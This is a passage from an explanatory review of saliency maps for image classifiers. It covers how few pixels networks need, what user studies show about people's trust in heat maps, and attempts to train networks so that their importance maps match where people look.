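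All these experiments show that a collection contains a shortcut, but not that a network trained on whole faces uses it, since the face may be easier to learn from than the wall.

### Newer networks

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched 1,000 ImageNet pictures for small sufficient sets, using 15 networks. Six were transformers, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and relates every patch to the others. The search hides combinations of areas, ranks pixels by how often they matter to the label, and adds them in that order until the network gives its original label.

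The largest networks generally needed the smallest share of the picture to keep their label. EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion weights, needed an average of 5.4 per cent. The three ResNet-152 versions needed 13 to 14 per cent, and the three Inception networks 23 to 25 per cent. EVA Giant was also more accurate than all of these, so the problem persists in better networks. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, or that large networks handle masked pictures better.

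Different networks also used different pixels. The average Dice score between EVA Giant's sets and those of the best Inception network was 0.14, and the highest score between any two designs was 0.30. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) describes a related pattern in 32 older networks, where the more powerful networks correctly classified more pictures from the background alone, with the object masked.

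The size of a sufficient set depends heavily on the method. Kelly and colleagues found that Inception v3 needed 24 per cent of the picture just to keep its label, while Carter and colleagues had kept it 90 per cent confident with 9 per cent of the picture. Carter and colleagues used only pictures that the network was already confident about, and their search could choose scattered pixels. The two teams also got opposite results for wrongly classified pictures. In Carter and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, these had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified pictures. Kelly and colleagues found that they had larger ones, by 2.6 per cent of the picture's area, so a small set isn't a dependable warning that the answer is wrong.

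Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the pixel sets from their search nearly always lay inside, or at least overlapped, an outline that people had drawn around the object. This makes the sets less alarming than border pixels, though the overlap can be very small. In one picture of a grey fox, which the best networks all called a hyena, the pixels lay on the animal's body but left out the black-striped tail that a person would look for. Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether people could recognise anything from the sets. For transformers, Carter and colleagues offer only an example from one network.

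### When a meaningless region points to a flaw

The clearest case is a region that can't contain relevant content, such as the wall behind a face. If a network trained on that region alone beats a properly calculated chance level, the dataset is flawed, and high accuracy on the dataset is poor evidence that a network recognises faces. Model and Shamir recommend photographing the classes in random order, or taking the training and test pictures in separate sessions.

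A plate under a pizza is different because plates go with pizzas outside ImageNet too, and people can also use such context, as they did with the faces above the kimonos. Relying on the plate limits where the network will work, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone collected the pictures badly. Erukude and colleagues propose a way to tell context from camera traces when no blank background is available. They apply a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail, and retrain the network. Accuracy fell from 59 to 50 per cent on a set of varied ImageNet photographs and stayed at 100 per cent on COIL-20. They tried this on only six collections, so the test's result is more a warning sign than proof.

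Scattered pixels on the object are the weakest sign of a flaw. Their colours and positions may be sound evidence that people don't use, because human vision depends on connected shapes. Testing the pattern on pictures from another source, as Model and Shamir did with cars and animals, is the way to find out. Carter and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,000 pictures. Networks trained on selected pixels did about as well on it as networks trained on whole pictures, with 83 to 89 per cent accuracy. But the original networks had again selected the test pixels, and the new pictures came from the same large archive as the old ones, so we can't tell from the result whether the networks used sound evidence or a shared flaw.

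To find out whether the network depends on the sky around the traffic light, someone would have to put a different sky in the complete photograph and see whether the network still recognises the light.

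## What people conclude about a classifier from a marked region

Most people who see a heat map have only the photograph, the marked region and perhaps the predicted label to help them decide what the classifier will do and whether to believe it. They can't alter the photograph and run the network again. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) proposed and tested a formula for this reasoning in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*.

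### Belief projection

When people know little about someone's opinions, they tend to assume those opinions resemble their own. Yang, Folke and Shafto think people also assume that a classifier sees and decides as they do, which is called belief projection. For example, someone who sees a toaster in a photograph expects the classifier to output "toaster".

A marked region can change that expectation. According to the theory, viewers compare it with the region they would have marked themselves to justify each possible answer, and they shift towards the answer whose region is more similar. If $P(c \mid x)$ is the belief, before seeing the map, that the network will put picture $x$ in class $c$, then the belief after seeing the map $e$ is

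$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{P(c \mid x)\, \exp(-\lambda d_c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c' \mid x)\, \exp(-\lambda d_{c'})}$$

Here $d_c$ is the distance between the map and the region the viewer would have drawn for class $c$. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two maps, so it is 0 if they have the same pattern and 1 if they don't overlap. The decay rate $\lambda$ determines how fast support for a class falls as the distance grows. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as the things become less similar.

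Suppose someone thinks the network is 80 per cent likely to output "toaster" and 20 per cent likely to output "quill". The map is 1.0 away from the region this person would draw for a toaster and 0.2 away from the one they would draw for a quill, and the decay rate is 2. The toaster gets 0.8 × e<sup>−2</sup> = 0.108 and the quill 0.2 × e<sup>−0.4</sup> = 0.134. Dividing by the total of 0.242 gives the quill about 55 per cent. The person may still see a toaster but now expects the network to output "quill".

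The formula also implies that some maps change a person's belief very little. With a decay rate of 2, someone who was 95 per cent sure of "toaster" would give "quill" at most 28 per cent after seeing the map, even if it matched the quill region perfectly and missed the toaster region completely. If the map is equally far from both regions, the exponential terms cancel and the belief does not change. This is likely when the two answers are similar breeds of dog, because people would mark much the same parts of the animal for either.

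### How well the formula predicted people's answers

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory on 89 photographs from 30 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 had classified 30 of the photographs correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw two labels for each photograph and chose the one they thought the network had given. One label was the true class, and the other was the network's wrong answer or, if the network was right, a class it often confuses with the true one.

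Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and their answers supplied the starting beliefs. Another 46 also saw a map made by hiding random parts of the photograph, as RISE does. In a separate task, 65 people drew the region for the true label and 72 drew the region for the other label. The averaged drawings served as the regions viewers would expect.

Without a map, participants chose the true label 73 per cent of the time, although the network had labelled only a third of the photographs correctly. With a map, they were better at predicting the network's errors and slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. Across photographs, the share of people who predicted the network's answer had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share that the formula gave.

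That figure makes the part of the theory about maps look stronger than it is. The formula starts with other people's answers to the same photographs, and those answers already separate the photographs on which the network behaves as people expect from those on which it doesn't. A fairer test is whether comparing regions adds anything to these starting beliefs, and it did, by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers replaced the exponential with a curve that doesn't fall steadily, the formula did no better than the starting beliefs alone. Its predictions also got slightly worse when they measured distance by adding up pixel-by-pixel differences.

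The drawings have two weaknesses. Participants were told just to enclose the object for the true label, but to enclose the regions that "the robot" had attended to for the other label. These are different tasks, so some of the difference in distance may come from the wording. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew regions for the true label, because their drawings were too far from the average. The expected region therefore reflects only people who drew similar regions, and an individual viewer might have a quite different region in mind.

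### When maps help people foresee errors

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, had run a larger experiment of the same kind. Its 631 participants each predicted ResNet-50's answers for about 150 photographs, two-thirds of which the model had misclassified. The 15 conditions used different combinations of maps, example pictures of both classes and class names. The main comparison was between 76 people who saw no explanation and 66 who saw maps with helpful examples.

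The last column of the table gives sensitivity, which here measures how well people distinguished the pictures the network classified correctly from those it misclassified. It is calculated from the group averages.

| Study and display | Errors foreseen | Correct answers foreseen | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Vong and colleagues: no explanation | 32.5% | 85.3% | 0.60 |
| Yang, Vong and colleagues: maps and examples | 44.0% | 78.9% | 0.65 |
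| Yang, Folke and Shafto: no explanation | 33% | 86% | 0.64 |
| Yang, Folke and Shafto: maps | 47% | 83% | 0.88 |

In the 2021 study, people foresaw more errors mainly because they expected more errors everywhere, including on pictures the network classified correctly. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell those pictures from the ones it got wrong, hardly changed. In the 2022 study, their sensitivity also improved, but they still foresaw fewer than half of the errors, which is worse than choosing between the two labels at random.

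More doubt is useful when a network is wrong two-thirds of the time, but few people would use such a network. At the rates in the 2021 study, explanations improve predictions overall only if the network is wrong on more than about 36 per cent of the pictures, and at the rates in the 2022 study, only if it is wrong on more than about 18 per cent. If a network is right nine times out of ten, people would predict its answers slightly worse with explanations than without them at either study's rates.

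Average results don't show where maps are most useful. Yang, Vong and colleagues had seven raters judge how familiar each pair of classes was. Without explanations, people were especially bad at predicting errors on familiar classes, because they found those pictures easy to classify and expected the network to get them right. Maps helped most with these errors. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a barn as a flagpole. Anyone can tell the two apart, so a viewer can notice that the map gives more weight to the weathervane on top than to the building and suspect a mistake. Someone who can't tell a Norwich terrier from a Border terrier can't judge whether a map marks the right part of the dog. For correct answers on unfamiliar classes, well-chosen example pictures helped more than maps.

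The familiarity result fits belief projection, but participants may simply have assumed that the network is usually right. People can act on that assumption only when they know the right answer, which they do more often for familiar classes. Neither study asked participants what they themselves thought each picture showed. An experiment could separate the two explanations by using pictures that people reliably misjudge, since someone who projects their own beliefs would expect the network to make the same mistake.

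A network can also influence a person's own judgement of a picture. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, had people predict whether a classifier would label a picture correctly. Some also saw the picture's nearest neighbours, the pictures that the network's lower layers represented most similarly. The neighbours improved people's predictions, but there were signs that they sometimes changed people's own opinion of what the picture showed. If heat maps have the same effect, they may shift a viewer's idea of the right region towards the marked one.

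### Believing wrong predictions

In the experiments on belief projection, participants knew that the network might be wrong and had to predict its answer. A user more often sees the answer and has to decide whether to accept it. Kim and colleagues studied this situation in *HIVE*, with 950 participants, 50 in each of 19 studies. The participants' ratings of matched bird patches were one part of the project.

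In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph, one prediction and its explanation, and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants would have to rely on the explanation. Besides Grad-CAM and the two prototype networks, they tested BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and shows it as a heat map. The table gives the shares of correct and incorrect predictions that participants believed.

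| Explanation | Birds: right / wrong | ImageNet: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% / 67.2% | 70.8% / 55.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% / 57.6% | 66.0% / 64.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% / 53.6% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% / 62.8% | – |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions in every study. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong. Their design doesn't quite establish this, because no group judged predictions without an explanation. People may tend to answer "correct" when they have little information. The table does show that the explanations gave people little help in telling right predictions from wrong ones, especially for Grad-CAM on birds.

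*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people judged more of a language model's answers to be correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest when the explanation described both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content. A heat map has no obvious way to include an argument against the prediction, unless it comes with a second map for a rival class.

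In Kim and colleagues' distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and tried to pick the correct class, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, they were right 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong. When asked instead which class the network had chosen, participants answered correctly for 53.6 per cent of the wrong predictions. They could therefore learn something about the network's answer from the maps, but almost nothing about whether to accept it.

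Showing the true label on ImageNet pictures didn't help people with this task, and average accuracy with Grad-CAM fell slightly, from 51.2 to 49.2 per cent for correct predictions. Kim and colleagues suggest that a label leads people to prefer the map that best covers the named object, which isn't necessarily the map for the network's answer. The theory of expected regions would predict this preference. In the agreement task, however, participants' confidence barely correlated with how well Grad-CAM maps located the object. Without a class name, people may not have known which object the map was supposed to cover.

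Participants valued the explanations anyway. Before switching to a network without explanations, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

### Whether maps make people more accurate

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include people who saw no map. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the label that ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Others also saw one of the following:

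- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels of a given total area that raise the network's confidence most;
- a map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object and knows nothing about the classifier;
- the three training pictures of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly.

A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest were adversarial pictures, which contain tiny changes designed to make the network fail. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether the label was right.

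| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, none of the maps made a notable difference. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar pictures than with the confidence score alone. Most participants knew little about dog breeds, and Nguyen and colleagues observed that the maps usually marked a large part of the dog's body without singling out a feature that identified the breed. On adversarial pictures of dogs, any explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label.

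The results were more favourable to maps when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in practice. A program that accepted every ImageNet label above a certain confidence was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and those who also saw a map did better, reaching up to 88.8 per cent. The maps seem to have helped, but the map of the eye-catching object produced most of the same benefit. Since that map contains no information about the classifier, people can't have gained from it by learning what the network used. Perhaps it directed their attention to the object that the label should describe. It also made them reject more labels, and they happened to reject many of the network's errors as a result.

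For dogs, the program alone scored 81.1 per cent under the same weighting. People given only the confidence score and people given a map did worse, while people shown similar pictures reached 82.9 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps that fit a human-drawn box around the object helped people more. The correlations between fit and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. A region can match what people consider important without helping them decide whether the label is right, because the network may have relied on the correct animal and still misclassified it.

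Eleven machine-learning researchers did the same task on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68 per cent of the time, and the six who used similar pictures were right 77 per cent of the time. These groups are too small to show which display is better for experts, but the results don't suggest that expertise makes heat maps much more useful.

### What 68 user studies have in common

Müller's 2024 review helps explain why such results vary so much. Of its 68 studies, 47 compared maps with no maps. Twenty-six of these found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm, and many reported more than one outcome. These counts don't account for effect size or study quality, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical tests. The review's account of the tasks in which maps helped is more useful than the counts.

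Maps helped most consistently when people had to find out whether a network relied on something it shouldn't, such as a background or a mark added to the picture. In some studies, participants said whether they would recommend a network for sale. With maps, they recommended biased networks less and sound ones more, though they didn't reject the biased ones completely. Professional developers also said in interviews that maps helped them spot unreasonable attention, but some developers stopped searching once they found one apparent problem in a few examples.

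Maps rarely helped people classify pictures themselves, whether the pictures were easy or hard. Doctors usually did no better with maps, and in one study maps led them to diagnose disease in normal images. The exception was training, as people who saw maps while learning to distinguish similar classes did better in later tests without maps.

Maps were usually more helpful for judging the network when it was wrong, but they helped people judge the picture only when the network was right. This makes sense if people use the marked region as a guide to the picture, because when the network is wrong, the region will often lead them to the wrong place or the wrong conclusion.

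According to Müller, a heat map shows where the evidence for a network's answer lies, but not how the network used it. The map is enough if the location itself reveals the problem. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which people predicted a network's answers. Maps helped them when the network relied on a misleading background and when it used distinct features to tell two kinds of leaf apart. The maps didn't help when the network confused two similar species of fox, because they looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. In the theory's terms, the marked region was about as close to the region people would draw for one species as for the other.

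Distorting maps usually made little difference to people's performance, which is surprising because a badly placed map should do harm if location is all that a map conveys. Müller suggests that in many experiments people didn't need to know where the evidence was, so the quality of the maps couldn't matter. In one study, well-placed maps were even a disadvantage, because they led people to agree with the network whether it was right or wrong.

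### Concept images of people on railway tracks

In the studies Müller reviewed, maps worked better when researchers combined them with information about what the network had recognised. Researchers can provide this, for example, by showing other pictures that activate the network similarly. A heat map that highlights a person near a railway line can't show whether the network used the person's distance from the track, posture or coat. If the similar pictures all show people close to the track, in different coats and postures, distance probably mattered.

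In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people draw such conclusions. Fifty-nine participants saw pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated classifier's decision about whether the situation was dangerous. They said whether they agreed, then saw five concept images that supposedly activated the classifier in the same way. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how well the classifier had done its job.

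The concept images either kept or varied each feature of the original picture. The person's distance from the tracks, the direction they were facing and what they were doing were relevant to danger, but the background was not. A sound classifier should therefore produce concept images that keep the first three features and vary the background. If all five images share the original's background, the classifier probably relies on it to label a picture "dangerous" and may fail at another place along the line. An instruction video had warned participants that concept images that are too similar cast doubt on whether the classifier will recognise other images.

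Participants noticed when a relevant feature varied. Average ratings fell from 60.1 to 48.5 when distance varied, from 58.4 to 50.2 for direction and from 57.4 to 51.2 for action. Ratings did not differ significantly between backgrounds that stayed the same (55.0) and backgrounds that varied (53.6). Forty participants rated the two cases within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background, and only five correctly preferred varied ones.

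Participants didn't penalise overfitting, in which a classifier learns irrelevant details along with the relevant features. When all the relevant features stayed the same, a repeated background made no difference to their ratings. But they did reward something closer to shortcut learning, in which a classifier uses an irrelevant feature instead of a relevant one. When distance and direction varied but action stayed the same, they gave higher ratings if the background was also the same. Müller and Klausing suggest that people wanted at least something in the concept images to match.

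The ratings don't prove that people failed to see the repetition. Participants were asked how well the classifier had done its job, but they may have answered the easier question of whether the concept images showed what matters for danger. They would then have ignored the background even if they noticed it. Asking which features the classifier had used would distinguish people who missed the repetition from those who noticed it but didn't understand what it implied. The participants were also novices, and the classifier was not real. The problem would probably be harder to spot with a real network, which might respond to sunny weather or rural scenery in general, without ever repeating exactly the same view.

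An earlier railway study by Müller, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), found a similar preference for close matches. Participants gave equally low ratings when the concept images showed people doing various things on the tracks and when all the images showed the same wrong action. They seem to have treated a classifier's ability to generalise as an error.

### Surprising regions and expected ones

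There is good evidence that a surprising region can expose a flaw. With the weathervane on the barn and the misleading backgrounds in Müller's review, people had a firm idea of the right region, and the map marked a different one. A heat map can expose a flaw to viewers without special training if they know the classes and the flaw lies in a particular place.

But a surprising map can also make people doubt a network that is right. In both experiments on belief projection, people became less likely to expect a correct answer when the network was right, and in the 2022 study 33 of the 89 maps made people's predictions worse. A network can be right for reasons that look odd, as when it uses the faces above the kimonos. The attribution method may also have marked the wrong region. A surprising map is therefore a reason to test the network, for example by changing the marked area, before deciding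 whether to reject it.

A map that marks the region people expect is weaker evidence about the classifier than it seems. The map may mark the dog because the network recognised the breed, because it confused the breed with a similar one, or because Grad-CAM would have marked any dog in the picture. All three lead to much the same map, so seeing it should hardly change anyone's opinion of the classifier. People's opinions seem to change anyway, and the problem is probably worse because they often can't tell whether a person or a program selected a region.

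A rare flaw can also go unnoticed when the maps someone checks mark the expected regions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a network may rely on a misleading feature that only some pictures contain, and its maps for the others can look sensible. Suppose the feature appears in 5 per cent of the pictures and the map marks it every time. Someone who checks 20 maps at random has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it, and would need to check 59 to reduce that chance below 5 per cent.

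The study describes SpRAy, a procedure that makes this search easier by sorting the maps for a whole collection into clusters of similar ones. A small group of pictures with an unusual marked region then stands out, and a person needs to inspect only a few maps from each cluster. This works only if the misleading feature occupies its own region of the picture. If a network has learned to associate danger with sunny weather, which isn't confined to one region, its maps might still mark the trespasser every time.

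## Training networks to look where people look

Researchers can try to remove the mismatch, rather than explain it to users, by training a network until its importance maps match people's. If the network stops using the regions it originally relied on and stays as accurate, those regions were not necessary for its accuracy. However, a map can change while the decision stays the same, so a map that matches people's is not enough to show that the network has stopped using those regions.

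### ClickMe and harmonised networks

Linsley and colleagues created ClickMe to collect enough human maps for training, and its players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet pictures. The researchers added a module to ResNet-50 that multiplies the feature maps by a learned mask, which strengthens some places and weakens others. During training, they penalised both wrong labels and masks that differed from the ClickMe maps. Accuracy on new pictures was 50.7 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent for the same network trained without the human maps. Boxes around the objects helped less, and the maps did not help a ResNet-50 without the module. Both accuracies are low because the team trained on only about 300,000 pictures. Hints about where to look are probably most useful when data is scarce.

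Fel and colleagues used all of ImageNet. Their comparison of 84 networks had shown that beyond a certain accuracy, better networks matched people less well, and they wanted to know whether this was unavoidable. Their method, the neural harmoniser, adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(h))^+ \big\rVert$$

Here $g$ is the network's map, the gradient of its output for each pixel, and $h$ is the ClickMe map. $P_i$ shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, and $z$ rescales it to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so that only the more important areas count. The number $\lambda$ determines how much the penalty matters. (The full loss also includes a standard penalty on large weights.)

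Harmonising a vision transformer (ViT) improved its accuracy by 4 per cent and raised its match with the human maps from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent of the level of agreement between people. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 became more human-like but hardly more accurate. High accuracy therefore doesn't require a network to rely on different regions from those people use. The human maps' contribution to accuracy is less certain for the ViT. Fel and colleagues describe training VGG16 and ResNet50 with the same recipe but without the maps, to check that the recipe alone didn't raise accuracy, but they don't describe this check for the ViT.

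They also compared the networks' decisions with people's. The 199 participants had about half a second to say whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1 and 100 per cent of the area marked in Clicktionary visible. As more of that area appeared, the harmonised ViT's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary ViT's, although its training didn't target this. The result doesn't depend on any attribution method, so it is good evidence that harmonising changed how the network decides. It doesn't show that the network stopped using backgrounds, because noise covered the background in these pictures.

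Linsley and colleagues (2025) add that harmonised networks respond to adversarial changes more like humans do and better predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. ClickMe is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

### Tuning a transformer on human fixations

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, April 2026) adjusted an already trained transformer, Google's ViT-B/16, to match where people look. In each of the model's 12 layers, each of the picture's 196 patches collects information from the others, in proportions set by attention weights that add up to 1. An extra element, the class token, collects the information for the final classification.

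Knights turned the attention weights into a map with a procedure called attention rollout. Each layer has 12 sets of attention weights, called heads, and rollout averages them into one table $A^{(\ell)}$. It adds the identity matrix $I$, because each patch also keeps its own information, rescales the rows to add up to 1, and multiplies the resulting tables $\tilde A^{(\ell)}$ across the layers:

$$R = \tilde A^{(12)}\,\tilde A^{(11)} \cdots \tilde A^{(1)}$$

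The class token's row in $R$ gives one importance score per patch.

The human maps came from SALICON, a dataset of mouse movements recorded as a substitute for gaze while people viewed pictures without a task. Knights used 10,000 of its pictures for training and 5,000 for testing. The training loss gave equal weight to two penalties, one for differences between the rollout map and the human map, and one for any change in the final class token compared with an untouched copy of the network. Knights trained only the attention layers, which contain about a third of the network's weights.

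As a control, Knights trained another copy with the human maps shuffled, so that each picture had a map from a different picture. Shuffling keeps general habits, such as looking at the centre, but removes any connection to what the picture shows. Five measures compared the networks' maps with the human ones:

- Pearson correlation measures how closely the two maps rise and fall together.
- Normalised scanpath saliency is the network's average attention at the places people looked at, in standard deviations above its overall average.
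- AUC-Judd measures how well the network's attention separates those places from the rest, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one map is from the other when both are treated as probabilities, with 0 for identical maps.
- Similarity adds up the smaller of the two values at every pixel, after scaling each map to a total of 1.

The tuned network did better than both the original and the control on all five measures, and its correlation with the human map rose for every test picture. Knights also checked for three human tendencies: looking more at people and animals than at other things, looking more at small objects than at large ones, and concentrating on a few places. The first two rows of the table give differences in attention per unit of area. The third gives entropy, which is lower when attention is more concentrated and is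 15.61 bits for a completely even map.

| Tendency | People | Original network | Shuffled control | Tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate minus inanimate | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small minus large objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Entropy (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

Tuning closed about 14 per cent of the gap between the networks and people for animate things, 43 per cent for object size and 10 per cent for entropy.

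Knights compared accuracy using Bayes factors, which here measure how much better the results fit "no difference" than "some difference". The factor was 222 for ImageNet, 243 for ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur or fog, and 89 for ObjectNet, a collection of pictures with varied viewpoints and backgrounds. All three are strong evidence that average accuracy stayed the same.

### Whether "no cost" means that the regions changed

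The tuned network kept its accuracy, but the training was designed to ensure this. Knights froze the final layer, which takes only the class token as input, and half of the loss penalised changes to that token. If that token stayed the same, so would every answer. The penalty discouraged changes in the answers but did not prevent them all, since accuracy rose for some classes and fell for others.

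If the tuned network gave the same output as the original for every picture, including pictures with parts hidden, its model-relevant regions would be the same as before, however closely its rollout map matched where people look.

This is possible because rollout uses only the attention weights, while a patch contributes its weight times a value computed from the patch. If patch A has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 1, and patch B has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 4, both contribute 0.8. Swapping the weights and the values reverses the map but leaves both contributions the same. Knights's training could change the values as well as the weights. A real network couldn't make this swap perfectly for every picture, but it could change in this direction. The harmoniser's gradient map is tied more closely to the output, because changing a network's gradients also changes how it responds to at least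 small changes in the picture.

Knights acknowledges that the three tendencies may only reflect imitation of the human maps, but gives two arguments against this. The first is that nothing in the training referred explicitly to animals or object size, and the second is that the preference for large objects became a preference for small ones. Neither argument is strong. The human maps contain both tendencies, so a network that copies the maps will copy the tendencies too. The original preference for large objects was so slight that a modest shift reversed it, and about two-fifths of that shift also occurred in the control, where the maps were paired with the wrong pictures.

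The choice of human maps also limits the conclusion. People viewing a picture without a task aren't selecting what shows its class, and we saw earlier that the task changes which regions people choose. In Linsley and colleagues' test with flashed pictures, people reached their best accuracy with less than half of the ClickMe area visible, but with SALICON's maps they needed the whole picture. So even a perfect match with SALICON wouldn't mean that a network uses the parts people need for recognition.

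When Knights repeated the procedure on a ResNet-50, using Grad-CAM maps, the correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent. Knights suggests that transformers are uniquely suited to this training because their attention is separate from the rest of the calculation. But Fel and colleagues had made a ResNet-50 both more human-like and more accurate by training it with human maps from the start, so the failure was probably due more to this way of tuning a finished network than to convolutional networks in general.

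### Regions that work for a second network

Regions chosen by one network may also be useful to another without any retraining. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*. (A saccade is a quick eye movement from one spot to the next.) DINO, a transformer that learned from ImageNet pictures without labels and whose attention resembles human gaze, chose the regions. They cut out the 48-by-48-pixel square around DINO's highest attention, about 2 per cent of the picture, and gave only that square to a ResNet-50.

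The ResNet-50 classified DINO's squares more accurately than any others. Squares chosen by UNISAL, a network trained to predict human gaze, came second. Both did better than a square from the centre of the picture, which did better than squares from GBVS, an older gaze model based on features such as colour and contrast. Random squares came last. UNISAL predicts human gaze better than DINO does, so being closer to human gaze did not make a region more useful to the network. DINO may have had an advantage because it was trained on ImageNet, while only the first part of UNISAL was.

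DINO also led UNISAL by about five percentage points when Dallain and colleagues uncovered up to ten regions one after another for DINO's own classifier. This comparison is less fair than the one with single squares, because DINO's regions revealed more of the picture than UNISAL's.

The results fit the idea that a picture can contain several regions that are each enough to classify it, but they don't prove it. DINO and UNISAL often chose similar places first, so UNISAL may have succeeded partly because it found the same region. Dallain and colleagues report average accuracy, not how often two separate squares from the same picture both led to the right answer.

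*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) provides more direct evidence by applying the patch search of Shitole and colleagues to 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Each network averaged between 7 and 13 minimal sufficient sets per picture, usually with six to nine of the 49 patches in each set. The sets can share patches, so they aren't all separate regions. Still, a network with this many alternatives can often rely on a different set without losing accuracy, which may be why training on human maps reduces accuracy so little.

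However, a region that is enough for one network may not be enough for another. When Jiang and colleagues uncovered parts of pictures in order of their importance to older convolutional networks, all the other types of network did well. The older networks did noticeably worse when the order came from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. A human region could likewise be enough for some networks but not others.

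### Scattered regions in transformers

The image regions a transformer relies on can be hard for people to interpret, even when it is more accurate than convolutional networks. Reid and Arandjelović (2026), in *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?*, trained a transformer and a set of convolutional networks to recognise eight motifs on the backs of coins, such as an eagle or a shield. The transformer was usually more accurate, scoring 77 per cent against 71 per cent for eagles and 83 per cent against 67 per cent for Hercules. They mapped the important regions with a form of occlusion that covers rectangles of the picture.

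The transformer's regions were spread out and differed a lot even between very similar coins, and Reid and Arandjelović found few patterns in them. The convolutional networks' regions were easy to describe and stayed in nearly the same place on every coin, but that place was often not on the motif, which is what a person would mark. The network for the cornucopia, a horn of plenty, used the top right of the coin, where the horn usually is. On coins that showed Jupiter holding an eagle, the eagle network used the back of his chair.

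The coin study is weak evidence about transformers in general. Its transformer had eight times as many weights as each convolutional network and had been pretrained on millions of other pictures. The labels came from auction descriptions that covered both sides of each coin, so a coin could be labelled as showing a horse that was only on the front. Reid and Arandjelović also judged the maps by eye instead of measuring how scattered they were.

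Jiang and colleagues' results may explain the scatter. They removed patches one at a time from each sufficient set and counted how many of the resulting smaller sets kept at least half of the original confidence. ResNet50 had about 300 such sets per picture, while the transformer Swin-T had about 7,300. Swin-T's confidence came from many patches together, and removing one lowered it only slightly. ResNet50 needed fewer patches, but its confidence fell quickly when one was missing. If the coin transformer works like Swin-T, covering any single rectangle would change its score only slightly, and small differences between coins could change which rectangle seems most important.

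But convolution itself may not be the cause, since ConvNeXt had about 5,400 of these smaller sets. The number fell by around 80 per cent when Jiang and colleagues changed how the networks rescale their internal values, from layer normalisation to the batch normalisation common in older convolutional networks.

### Maps from a vision-language model

Because collecting half a million human maps is expensive, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, used a vision-language model, WeCLIP+, to generate the maps from a short text prompt. They first trained a small convolutional network to match these maps, then trained it to match them while classifying handwritten digits.

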